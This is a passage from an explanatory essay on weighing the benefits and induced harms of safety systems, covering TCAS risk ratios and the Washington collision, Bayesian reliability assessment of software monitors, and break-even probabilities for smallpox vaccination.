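Suppose 100 out of a million encounters would end in a collision without TCAS. TCAS fails to resolve 5% of these, which leaves five collisions. It also has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of causing a collision in each harmless encounter, which adds about 20 more. That makes about 25 collisions instead of 100, a risk ratio of 25%. The table shows what happens if fewer encounters are dangerous.

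| Collisions per million encounters without TCAS | Unresolved | Induced | Total with TCAS | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 45% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 105% |

The number of encounters per flight hour cancels out of the ratio. If aircraft met twice as often, the number of collisions would double both with and without TCAS. The frequency of bird strikes cancelled out in the same way for the load reduction device.

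The share of encounters that are dangerous still affects the result when it is expressed as a ratio, because TCAS can prevent a collision only in a dangerous encounter but can cause one in a harmless encounter. In this example, TCAS does net harm if fewer than about 21 encounters per million are dangerous, even with the same software and pilots.

Engineers who test such a system only on dangerous encounters will therefore miss most of the harm it does. The system's value also depends on how well everything else works. If controllers halved the number of dangerous encounters from 100 to 50 per million, TCAS would prevent a net 27.5 collisions per million encounters instead of 75, because it would still cause 20.

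### The results for version 7.1

The real system did much better than the one in the example. The next table gives its risk ratios in the American model and in an older European one. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic control, developed the European model from radar data over southern England and France for a study called ACASA.

| Situation | American model, 7.0 | American model, 7.1 | European model, 7.0 | European model, 7.1 |
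|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews obey TCAS | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

Whether pilots follow the system's instructions affects the risk far more than which version is installed. When one crew ignores its instruction, the risk ratio with version 7.1 rises sixfold. Unresolved near mid-air collisions become about four times as common. Induced ones become about 14 times as common, because the crew that obeys may fly into the other aircraft's path.

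The two models' risk ratios differ by a factor of about two in the harder cases. Espindle and colleagues point to how the aircraft moved. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones, and the height of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS to predict. A risk ratio therefore depends on the airspace as well as the device. The base rate does not explain the difference, because it is almost the same in both models, at 0.0030 near mid-air collisions per encounter in America and 0.0028 in Europe. Encounters were seven times as frequent per flight hour in America, but that cancels out of the risk ratio.

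With version 7.1 of TCAS and both crews following its instructions, induced collisions account for only 0.31 percentage points of the 1.59%. If the chance of an induced collision per encounter stayed the same, dangerous encounters would have to be about 320 times rarer than in the model for TCAS to do net harm. If one crew ignores TCAS, induced collisions account for 4.27 points, and dangerous encounters would have to be only about 22 times rarer.

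The American base rate may be too high. At 0.003 near mid-air collisions per encounter, the 393,077 recorded encounters would have produced about 1,200 near mid-air collisions without TCAS, and about 120 actual collisions, in nine months. Far fewer occurred, even among small aircraft that had no TCAS. One likely reason is that real pilots sometimes see each other at the last moment and swerve. If the true base rate were a tenth of the model's, the risk ratio would be about 4% if both crews obeyed TCAS and 48% if only one did. TCAS would still be well worth having, but it would be less effective than the published figures suggest.

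The decision to upgrade from version 7.0 to 7.1 was easier. In encounters where one crew ignores TCAS, the study estimated that 7.1 would prevent 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours that 7.0 would allow, and would allow 6.3 that 7.0 would prevent, a ratio of about 30 to 1. When both crews obey, the ratio is about 18 to 1, so upgrading was the better choice however often pilots obeyed.

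Counting near mid-air collisions could not have settled this. At 6.3 per billion flight hours, the upgrade would cause about one every five years across all the traffic in the American study, and nobody could have recognised that the upgrade was the cause.

The encounter model includes only two aircraft, so it cannot be used to test whether avoiding one aircraft brings a pilot too close to a third. Lincoln Laboratory checked this for one of the changes in version 7.1 by recreating real encounters near Boston, including the surrounding traffic. The change caused no extra resolution advisories involving a third aircraft, but the researchers could recreate only about 130 of their 518 recorded encounters. By the rule of three, finding no extra advisories in 130 encounters is consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

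### Adding broken equipment and disobedient crews

The risk ratios above assume that the equipment works. To include breakdowns, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its possible causes. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough to produce the event, while at an "and" gate, all of them have to happen. If the causes are rare and independent, their probabilities add at an "or" gate and multiply at an "and" gate.

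For TCAS, the unwanted event might be an unresolved dangerous encounter. This can happen if the other aircraft's transponder is not transmitting, the TCAS unit has failed, a crew does not follow the system's advice, or the advice is not good enough even though everyone does the right thing. An engineer uses maintenance records, flight recordings and simulations to estimate how often each of these happens.

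Suppose that in 2% of encounters between two airliners one transponder is silent and TCAS gives no protection at all. In another 10%, one crew ignores its instruction, and in the remaining 88% everything works. With version 7.1 in the American model, the overall risk ratio is

0.02 × 100% + 0.10 × 9.61% + 0.88 × 1.59% = 4.4%

Nearly half of the remaining risk comes from silent transponders, though they affect only one encounter in fifty. Halving their number would lower the risk ratio to 3.4%. Upgrading the software from 7.0 to 7.1 lowers it by only 0.04 percentage points. Modelling each step can show where money would do the most good without waiting for the great many collisions that a count would need.

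The sum assumes that dangerous encounters are equally common in all three groups. That may be wrong. A crew that ignores TCAS because it can see the other aircraft is in less danger than one that ignores it because a controller has given a conflicting order. Multiplying at an "and" gate is riskier still, because darkness or a confused controller can defeat several protections at once. (A later section takes up this problem, with the 737 Max as one of its cases.)

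### The reversal flaw

TCAS can reverse an instruction, for example from "climb" to "descend", if the first one is not working, but version 7.0 sometimes failed to do so. If one crew descended when told to climb, and the other descended as instructed, both aircraft could keep descending together without TCAS changing its advice.

According to Espindle and colleagues, European engineers discovered the flaw through modelling in early 2000. In January 2001 a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan. The 747's crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the DC-10's crew had a TCAS instruction to descend. The 747 manoeuvred violently to avoid the DC-10, injuring passengers. In July 2002 a controller's order again conflicted with TCAS, this time over Überlingen in Germany. A Tupolev airliner descended on the controller's order, a Boeing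 757 freighter descended on a TCAS instruction, and they collided, killing 71 people. Investigators believe that the flaw contributed to both events, because a timely reversal of its instruction might have led the crew following TCAS to climb.

This is good evidence for modelling, since the simulations revealed a fault that nobody had yet seen in service. It also shows that finding a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic only after the two events, and after monitoring from 2001 to 2005 had found more cases. European rules required the new version on existing airliners from December 2015. The airliner in the 2025 Washington collision was still using version 7.0.

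The monitoring also revealed that some pilots misunderstood an instruction, a problem that the simulations had missed. In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend less steeply, but an unexpectedly large number did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The simulated pilots in the study of version 7.1 never misunderstand an instruction, so the study's risk ratios leave out the main intended benefit of this change.

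How dangerous was the reversal flaw? Eurocontrol's SIRE+ project put the risk with version 7.0 at 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or about one in 37 million hours. Part of its work was to estimate how often an encounter with the flaw would end in a near mid-air collision. It had eight examples, in which the aircraft had missed each other by an average of 4,860 feet horizontally and 223 feet vertically. It assumed that the miss could fall with equal probability anywhere in a rectangle of those dimensions, and divided the area that counts as a near mid-air collision by the area of the rectangle:

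(100 × 500) / (223 × 4,860) = 0.046

Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, pointed out a mistake in Eurocontrol's estimate. If misses are spread evenly over a rectangle, the average miss lies at its centre, so both sides should be twice as long. This makes the area four times as large and lowers the probability to 0.012. They also found from American radar data that very close passes are rarer than they would be if misses were evenly spread. Of 133 close encounters with a resolution advisory, 3.8% came within 500 feet horizontally, whereas an even spread would give 10.3%. Together, the two errors made Eurocontrol's estimate at least eight times too high.

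The correction for the size of the rectangle is arithmetic. The other correction is less certain, because the American encounters did not involve the flaw. Kuchar and colleagues acknowledged that the factor of eight would shrink if the flaw brought aircraft closer together vertically than they had assumed. That seems plausible, since the flaw leaves two aircraft descending together.

The eight examples included the Überlingen collision. If one near mid-air collision in ten is a real collision, Eurocontrol's figure gives about a 4% chance of at least one collision in eight encounters, and the American figure gives about 0.5%. The collision is a reason for caution about the lower figure, but it does not prove either figure wrong. Investigators always hear about a collision, while many encounters that ended safely probably went unnoticed, so the true number of encounters was surely more than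 eight.

Two competent teams disagreed by a factor of eight about how common the danger was, but both concluded that airlines should fix it. The absolute rate hardly mattered to that conclusion because the fix prevented far more near mid-air collisions than it caused.

### Why TCAS gives no instructions near the ground

TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, or to a climbing one below 1,100 feet. Below about 1,100 feet, it also does not tell aircraft to descend, because doing so could be dangerous. Wagner's slides for the NTSB's final meeting on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), describe the limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

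Early versions of TCAS gave arriving pilots instructions to avoid aircraft that were waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, which would make many of these alerts avoidable, but according to the NTSB, nobody lowered the altitude limits below which TCAS gives no instructions when the technology improved. Aircraft near an airport also pass close to each other on purpose, with pilots avoiding traffic by sight, and TCAS does not allow for this. An unnecessary instruction at 400 feet could make a crew abandon a landing and climb into other traffic.

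Encounters between aircraft are common near an airport, and very few of them are headed for a collision. The designers therefore accepted failures of omission close to the ground to avoid failures of commission.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner turning towards runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route that, at the shoreline, passed only about 75 feet below the normal approach to that runway. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner and would stay clear of it.

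The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") about 20 seconds before the collision. The aircraft was then about 450 feet above the ground, too low for TCAS to follow with an instruction to climb. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and both pilots were busy lining up with the runway. Many of the airline's pilots did not know the height below which TCAS stopped giving instructions. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed and that the design had made it ineffective.

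Lincoln Laboratory then simulated the encounter with different equipment, running each combination at least 100 times and varying the errors in the position data. If TCAS had been able to give instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision would have been more than 65% lower. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, would have reduced the risk by more than 90% with the same lower limit.

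These figures show what lower limits would have done in one encounter that ended in a collision. They do not estimate induced risk, because that arises mainly in encounters that would have ended safely, and there were many of those. Between 2021 and 2024, airliners near the airport recorded 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters, even though about half of the airliners were not set up to record them.

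Suppose lower limits had turned 5,000 of these warnings into instructions and had a 65% chance of preventing the one collision. They would have done net harm if more than one instruction in about 7,700 had led to an equally bad accident. Abandoning a landing is routine and probably much safer than that. But Washington makes lower limits look unusually good, because people chose to study it after the collision there. At most airports, the same number of instructions would be less likely to prevent a collision.

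Warnings alone can also do harm. In a simulator, investigators gave airline pilots a traffic advisory during the same approach. One captain looked for the traffic, found that the crew's own aircraft was now too high, and decided to abandon the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload as intolerable.

The height limits also hid the danger from people looking for it. A national safety programme used resolution advisories to find places where aircraft came too close. It found some risk near two bridges further from the airport, but none nearer, where TCAS gave no instructions. Flights near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, below the national average of 21.7, so the airport looked safer than most.

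Radar data showed that airliners and helicopters near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. If these encounters were evenly spread, as Eurocontrol assumes, a sixth of them, about 14, would have been within the limits for a near mid-air collision. If one in ten of those were a real collision, the airport should have expected about one collision in just over three years. That rate is clearly too high, since the airport had gone decades without a collision, but even a tenth of that rate should have caused alarm. The FAA had the data but did not make this calculation. Its reviewers examined 874 automatic reports of possible risk around the airport and classified none of them as a near mid-air collision.

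### The case for ACAS X

ACAS X uses the positions that aircraft broadcast and their transponder replies to estimate the probability that each aircraft is a threat. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, improves safety by 20% and gives 65% fewer alerts than TCAS. If both figures are right, ACAS Xa reduces both omissions and commissions, whereas most changes to an alarm threshold reduce one and increase the other.

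Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but as of January 2026 no airline had it in operation. European regulators did not accept it until 2025, and manufacturers would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe. ACAS Xa also has the same height limits as TCAS. In the Washington encounter, it would have given a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but still no instruction. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is unfinished. The simulations suggest it would have cut the risk by more than half if the Black Hawk had carried it, with no change to the airliner's equipment.

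The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners, but that it first evaluate lower height limits and then require them if they prove safe. Pilots in a NASA study, *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, March 2026), took a similar view. After discussing several scenarios, they unanimously favoured lower limits, as long as nuisance alerts near the ground did not increase significantly.

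Congress took up both ideas. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026) summarizes a bill from March that would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and benefits of changing the limits. The bill would also require airliners to carry ACAS Xa by 2031, with some extensions possible. On 7 December 2026 the leaders of four committees announced a compromise bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it requires aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots. The NTSB found in simulations that such a system could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look. It gives no instructions to climb or descend, so it is less likely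 than TCAS to send an aircraft into another's path.

The FAA has also acted to lower the base rate. According to AIN (2026), its head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency had found "a structural reliance on visual separation" in places where this was not enough, and had moved to prohibit the practice. Fewer encounters near airports should then be headed for a collision. That makes flying safer but weakens the case for lower TCAS limits, because there will be fewer collisions left to prevent and each unnecessary instruction will be as risky as before.

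To settle the question, engineers would need an encounter model for traffic close to the ground. The altitude bands in the 2009 study begin at 1,000 feet, so its low figures for induced risk do not cover the heights at which the limits apply. A new model would have to include ordinary landings, helicopters passing underneath and busy crews. Its results would depend heavily on how often those encounters are dangerous.

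## Combining prior evidence with test results

Engineers can model mid-air collisions because radar records enough cases of aircraft coming close to each other. A software fault may give no such warning, and for the most demanding uses, testing alone would take too long to rule one out. But engineers usually know a good deal about a safeguard before they test it. They may have a mathematical proof that the program does what its designers intended, a design simple enough to check line by line, or years of records from a similar device. Bayesian statisticians combine this evidence with the test results, so the tests have less to establish.

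### Updating on a record without failures

A prior is the probability someone gives a possibility before seeing the test results. Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior, the probability after seeing them, by raising the probability of possibilities that make those results more likely and lowering that of the others.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that an emergency shutdown device has no design faults, and a 10% chance that it has a fault that makes it fail on one demand in a thousand. (A demand is an occasion on which the device ought to act.) A device without faults passes every test. A faulty one passes 3,000 tests in a row with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the device has no faults is

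0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4%

The posterior depends on how likely the engineer thought a fault was and how often they thought it would cause a failure. A colleague who initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the device had no faults would reach 69% after the same tests. If the suspected fault caused a failure on only one demand in a million, a faulty device would almost certainly pass all 3,000 tests, so the first engineer's 90% would barely change.

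Prior confidence can greatly change how much testing a self-driving car needs. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does as well. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how many such miles the car needs if the assessor already has some confidence that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver. With 90% prior confidence, it needs 69 million miles, and with 10% it needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who started out 95% confident would need no test miles, so it is important to ask what that confidence is based on.

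### A simple backup that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a design in which prior evidence is unusually useful. A complex system does the work, and a second system protects against its failures. The second system is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous faults.

The idea came from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup was hard-wired and much simpler. Either could shut down the reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the software. The regulators settled for 10⁻³, partly because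 the backup could support a stronger claim. Extensive testing after licensing supported the 10⁻³ figure.

It is not safe to multiply the failure probabilities of two complex systems to estimate how often both will fail, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the backup by the probability that it has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, instead of by its failure probability. They call a component without such faults "perfect", and one that might have none "possibly perfect".

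Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Assume, pessimistically, that if B has a fault, it fails every time A does. Then both fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. But B either has a fault or does not, whatever the demand, so A's failure on one particular demand is no evidence about B. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

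where pA is the chance that A fails on a demand and pB the chance that B is imperfect.

In practice an assessor has to estimate both numbers, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needed, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for common-cause failures, meaning faults or circumstances that disable both systems at once. With C = 10⁻⁵, a failure probability of 10⁻³ for A and a 10⁻² probability that B is imperfect, the total is

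10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

Improving A and B further lowers the total little. If both figures were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the common-cause term would still keep the total just over 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim nothing lower than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, and Littlewood and Rushby accept that this term limits the reliability an assessor can claim for the whole system.

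Pessimistic assumptions can also have optimistic consequences. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) found that once failures of A appear in the record, the model can predict with certainty that the whole system is perfect. This happens because the model assumes that a faulty B always fails along with A, so if A fails once and B does not, B must have no faults. Popov also criticised models that record only whether the whole system failed. Such models count a test that B fails and A passes as a success, although it proves that B is imperfect.

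### The risk of a monitored system

A monitor does not do the main system's job. It watches for signs of danger and raises an alarm, after which the pilots or another system take over. This brings in failures of commission, because a false alarm can shut down a system that was working. Littlewood and Rushby's bound covers both kinds of failure:

risk per unit time ≤ c1(M1 + FA × PB1) + c2(M2 + FB2|np × PB2)

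The first half covers failures that the monitor misses:

- c1 is the loss when the main system fails dangerously and the monitor stays silent.
- M1 is the rate of such failures caused by parts that the two share, such as a sensor.
- FA is the rate at which the main system fails dangerously for any other reason.
- PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure.

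The second half covers false alarms:

- c2 is the loss from a false alarm.
- M2 is the rate of false alarms caused by shared parts.
- FB2|np is the rate of false alarms if the monitor has a fault that can produce them ("np" stands for "not perfect").
- PB2 is the probability that it has such a fault.

Suppose a missed failure costs c1 = 1, and the main system fails dangerously once in ten million hours (FA = 10⁻⁷). Shared parts cause a missed failure once in a billion hours (M1 = 10⁻⁹) and never a false alarm (M2 = 0). The monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of each kind of fault (PB1 = PB2 = 10⁻³), and if it has a fault that causes false alarms, it raises one every thousand hours (FB2|np = 10⁻³). The bound is then

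(10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³) + c2 × (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ + c2 × 10⁻⁶

Without the monitor, the risk would be about 10⁻⁷. The monitor cuts the risk from missed failures about ninetyfold, but its expected rate of false alarms is one per million hours, ten times the rate of the failures it is meant to catch. An assessor can therefore claim a net gain only if c2 is below about 0.1, meaning that a false alarm is less than a tenth as bad as a missed failure.

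Making the monitor less likely to miss a failure would hardly change this result, since shared parts already account for most of the 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Work on false alarms is much more useful. Littlewood and Rushby note that without good test evidence for FB2|np, an assessor may need a PB2 as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests can bring FB2|np down to about 10⁻³, and a PB2 of about 10⁻³ is then enough. The tests must produce no false alarms, because a single one would prove that the monitor is imperfect.

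The calculation also gives an upper bound, so a monitor that fails the test might still do more good than harm. The assessor could not show that from these numbers.

### Two aircraft whose monitors did not help

*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (AAIB, 2007), by the UK's accident investigators, describes a flight from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 by an Airbus A340, registration G-VATL. About 11 hours after take-off, in Dutch airspace, two of its four engines lost power because the tanks feeding them had run down, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. None of the 311 people aboard was hurt.

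Two computers on this type of aircraft control the pumps that move fuel between tanks. They compare their condition, and the healthier one commands the pumps. Both had known faults that day, within the limits allowed for flight. The one that rated as healthier could not send data to the rest of the aircraft, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and produced a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed.

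Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensors and could judge fuel levels better. If so, the designers guarded against a failure of commission by making the monitor depend on the system it was meant to check, which caused a failure of omission. The investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time. They also wanted American regulators to check that low-fuel warnings on other airliners were independent of the fuel control system, according to the *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from the CAA, the British aviation regulator.

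Littlewood and Rushby argue that a better monitor would have watched how fuel was distributed among the tanks. It would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and rarely given false alarms. A false alarm would have done little harm, since the crew would only have had to work through a checklist.

A false alarm was far more dangerous on American Airlines Flight 903. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data reaching the cockpit displays were physically plausible, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data link had failed. The stalled aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset. The main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery, when the pilots needed them.

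This monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the danger, which is not the kind of fault that PB2 measures. Littlewood and Rushby accept that "perfection" does not cover this choice. An implausible roll rate may be a good sign of a broken data link in normal flight but a bad one in a stall, so its accuracy has to be assessed separately. They concluded that a monitor was probably the wrong solution on this aircraft, and suggested either extra checks on the data or a data link that could tolerate faults.

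The bound also treats c2 as constant. On Flight 903, an emergency set off the false alarm, so the alarm came when it could do the most damage. An assessor who used the average harm from a blank display would have badly underestimated the risk, because most blank displays would occur in level flight.

### Stating only what one can defend

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution over all possible failure rates. Few experts can justify a complete one, so statisticians often fill the gaps with a convenient curve. When tests produce few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by relying only on beliefs that experts can defend. The statistician then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

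Bishop and colleagues worked out the simplest case. An expert states a single belief, a confidence w that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than r. Before any tests, the worst prior that fits this belief puts probability w on a failure rate of exactly r and the rest on a device that fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

w × r + (1 − w)

This is very pessimistic. To support a figure of 10⁻³, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true value is below 10⁻⁴.

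Tests help quickly, because a device that always fails cannot pass even one. After n tests without a failure, the worst prior places the doubtful part, 1 − w, on some other failure rate, z. The expected probability of failure becomes

[w × r × (1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − w) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [w × (1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − w) × (1 − z)ⁿ]

with z set to whatever value makes the answer largest. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the device fails on no more than 0.05% of demands. Before testing, the worst-case figure is 1.05%. After only 50 tests without a failure, it is 0.057%. The value of z is then about 2%, which is bad enough to be dangerous but low enough for a device to pass 50 tests with some luck.

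The figure never falls below r, however long the tests continue, because the expert has given no reason to believe in anything better. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the expert could also state a probability that the device has no faults. They think engineers can defend this belief more easily than a belief in a tiny failure rate, because a simple design and a proof can support it. People are known to be bad at estimating the extreme ends of a distribution.

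### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers often replace an old system with one they expect to be better. Adding a monitor to an existing system is one such change, but the monitor may introduce new faults. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how much the old system's record can support claims about the new system's reliability.

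Suppose an assessor has confidence u that the old system's failure probability is at most r, and confidence v that the new system is no worse than the old. If both beliefs are true, the new system's failure probability is also at most r. The probability that both are true is at least u + v − 1, however the two are related. The theorem states that the worst case for the new system is the formula above with

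w = u + v − 1

provided that this is positive. With u = 99%, v = 90% and r = 0.001, w is 89%. The expected failure probability is 11% before any tests, even though the assessor is nearly sure that the old system was good and fairly sure that the new one is no worse. The table shows how it falls as the new system passes tests, and how it changes if the assessor also sees some chance that the old system had no faults.

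| Tests passed by the new system | No stated chance that the old system was fault-free | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

After 10,000 tests, the answers in the bottom row differ by a factor of more than 160, although the test results are identical. The whole difference comes from what the assessor believed about the old system.

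Littlewood and colleagues also found that using an old system's prior for a new system can underestimate the new system's failure probability, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, updating the old system's prior on 100,000 tests without a failure gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the worst case is 26 in a million. A new system that is no worse than a bad one can still be mediocre. It might fail just rarely enough to get through the tests, and the old system's prior gives too little weight to that possibility.

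### Failures, linked tests and new surroundings

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the worst prior for a more general question, the chance that software will handle its next m demands correctly. Their solution also allows for failures during the tests. Suppose the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. With a full prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor can defend only a rough outline of that prior, giving the probability that the failure probability lies in each of three ranges, the assessor needs 46,861. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

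A single failure can do much more damage to a case that relies on the software having no faults. Suppose an assessor has stated only that there is some chance of this. One failure rules it out, and the assessor has said nothing else that excludes software that fails almost every time. The worst-case chance of surviving future demands drops to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

These calculations assume that one test result does not affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed how to include doubts about this assumption in the prior. Salako and Muhammad report that even slight links between test results can change the answer significantly.

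A system can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. In the example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has also handled 200 summer situations without a failure, the winter evidence raises confidence that it fails in fewer than one situation in a thousand from 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds less and less confidence,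 because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

### Whether the priors have earned their weight

Critics object that a strong prior may be just as unproven as the claim it supports. Daniels and Tudor quote a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of how a program was developed, because no available method gave results "in which confidence can be placed". Conservative inference protects against beliefs that the expert has not stated, but it does not answer this objection, because the stated beliefs may still be wrong.

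The inventors of these methods concede much of this. Littlewood and Rushby wrote that nobody had experience of assessing the probability that a component is imperfect, so they had little idea what values assessors would arrive at. They also wrote that C "presents great difficulty for an assessor". Littlewood and colleagues called the numbers in their replacement examples arbitrary and knew of no real case where anyone had quantified the belief that a new system was no worse than the one it replaced. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that assessing systems against very high reliability requirements will still require priors that strongly influence the result.

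In defence, Littlewood and Rushby point to the record of aircraft software. Regulators already accept programs for tasks where a catastrophic failure must be rarer than once in a billion hours, based on careful development and checking, and experience has so far supported those decisions. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this record is better explained by many of the programs having no dangerous faults than by all of them having a tiny failure rate.

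An assessor could also test the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems whose developers had also proved them free of safety faults, and finding what share really were, as far as long operation can show. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10⁻³ on the chance that a monitor is imperfect would take about 3,000 comparable monitors, all in use long enough to reveal their faults and none found to have any, and few industries have that many separate designs.

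The more harm a false alarm can do, the stronger the prior evidence has to be. If a false alarm in the worked example does a hundredth as much harm as a missed failure, the monitor passes the test even with a PB2 of nearly 1 in 100, which evidence from about 300 comparable monitors could support. If a false alarm can bring down the aircraft, as it might have on Flight 903, PB2 has to be below about 1 in 10,000, and supporting that would take evidence from 30,000 comparable monitors.

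## Finding the probability at which a safeguard breaks even

Nobody can test how often terrorists would release smallpox, and there are no near misses to count. For a danger like this, security analysts often start with the probability at which a safeguard would break even, then ask only whether the true probability is plausibly higher. Judging whether something is more likely than one in a thousand is usually easier than estimating how likely it is.

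This break-even probability comes straight from the test for net benefit. Setting the two sides equal, p × e × L = q × M, and solving for the base rate gives

break-even p = (q × M) / (e × L)

For the safeguard in the first worked example, the break-even probability is (10⁻⁶ × 5) / (0.9 × 100), or about one in 18 million. The assumed base rate of one in ten million is higher, but less than twice as high.

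Some safeguards do all their harm at the start, whether or not the danger ever arrives. Vaccinating people before a possible attack is one of them. The formula is then simpler still:

break-even p = deaths caused / deaths averted if the attack comes

An analyst who wants to include money adds the safeguard's cost to the top line, after putting a money value on each life.

### Smallpox vaccination before an attack

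Smallpox no longer circulates, but governments or terrorists may hold stocks of the virus, and in 2002 American officials were debating whether to resume vaccination. The vaccine contains a live relative of the virus and occasionally causes brain inflammation or death. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) simulated five ways an outbreak might start. In each, health authorities isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The researchers then asked what vaccinating people in advance would add.

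They expected that vaccinating health workers across the country would kill 25 people, and that vaccinating the public as well would bring the total to 482. They found that vaccinating health workers would save lives on balance if the probability was above 0.22 for an attack on a building, or above 0.002 for a "high-impact" attack on an airport.

Dividing 25 by each threshold gives the number of deaths that advance vaccination would avert in an attack, about 114 for the building and 12,500 for the airport. These are 38% and 23% of the deaths expected in those attacks. Both shares seem reasonable, since health workers would be among the first to meet infectious patients. The table applies the same reasoning to the other three scenarios.

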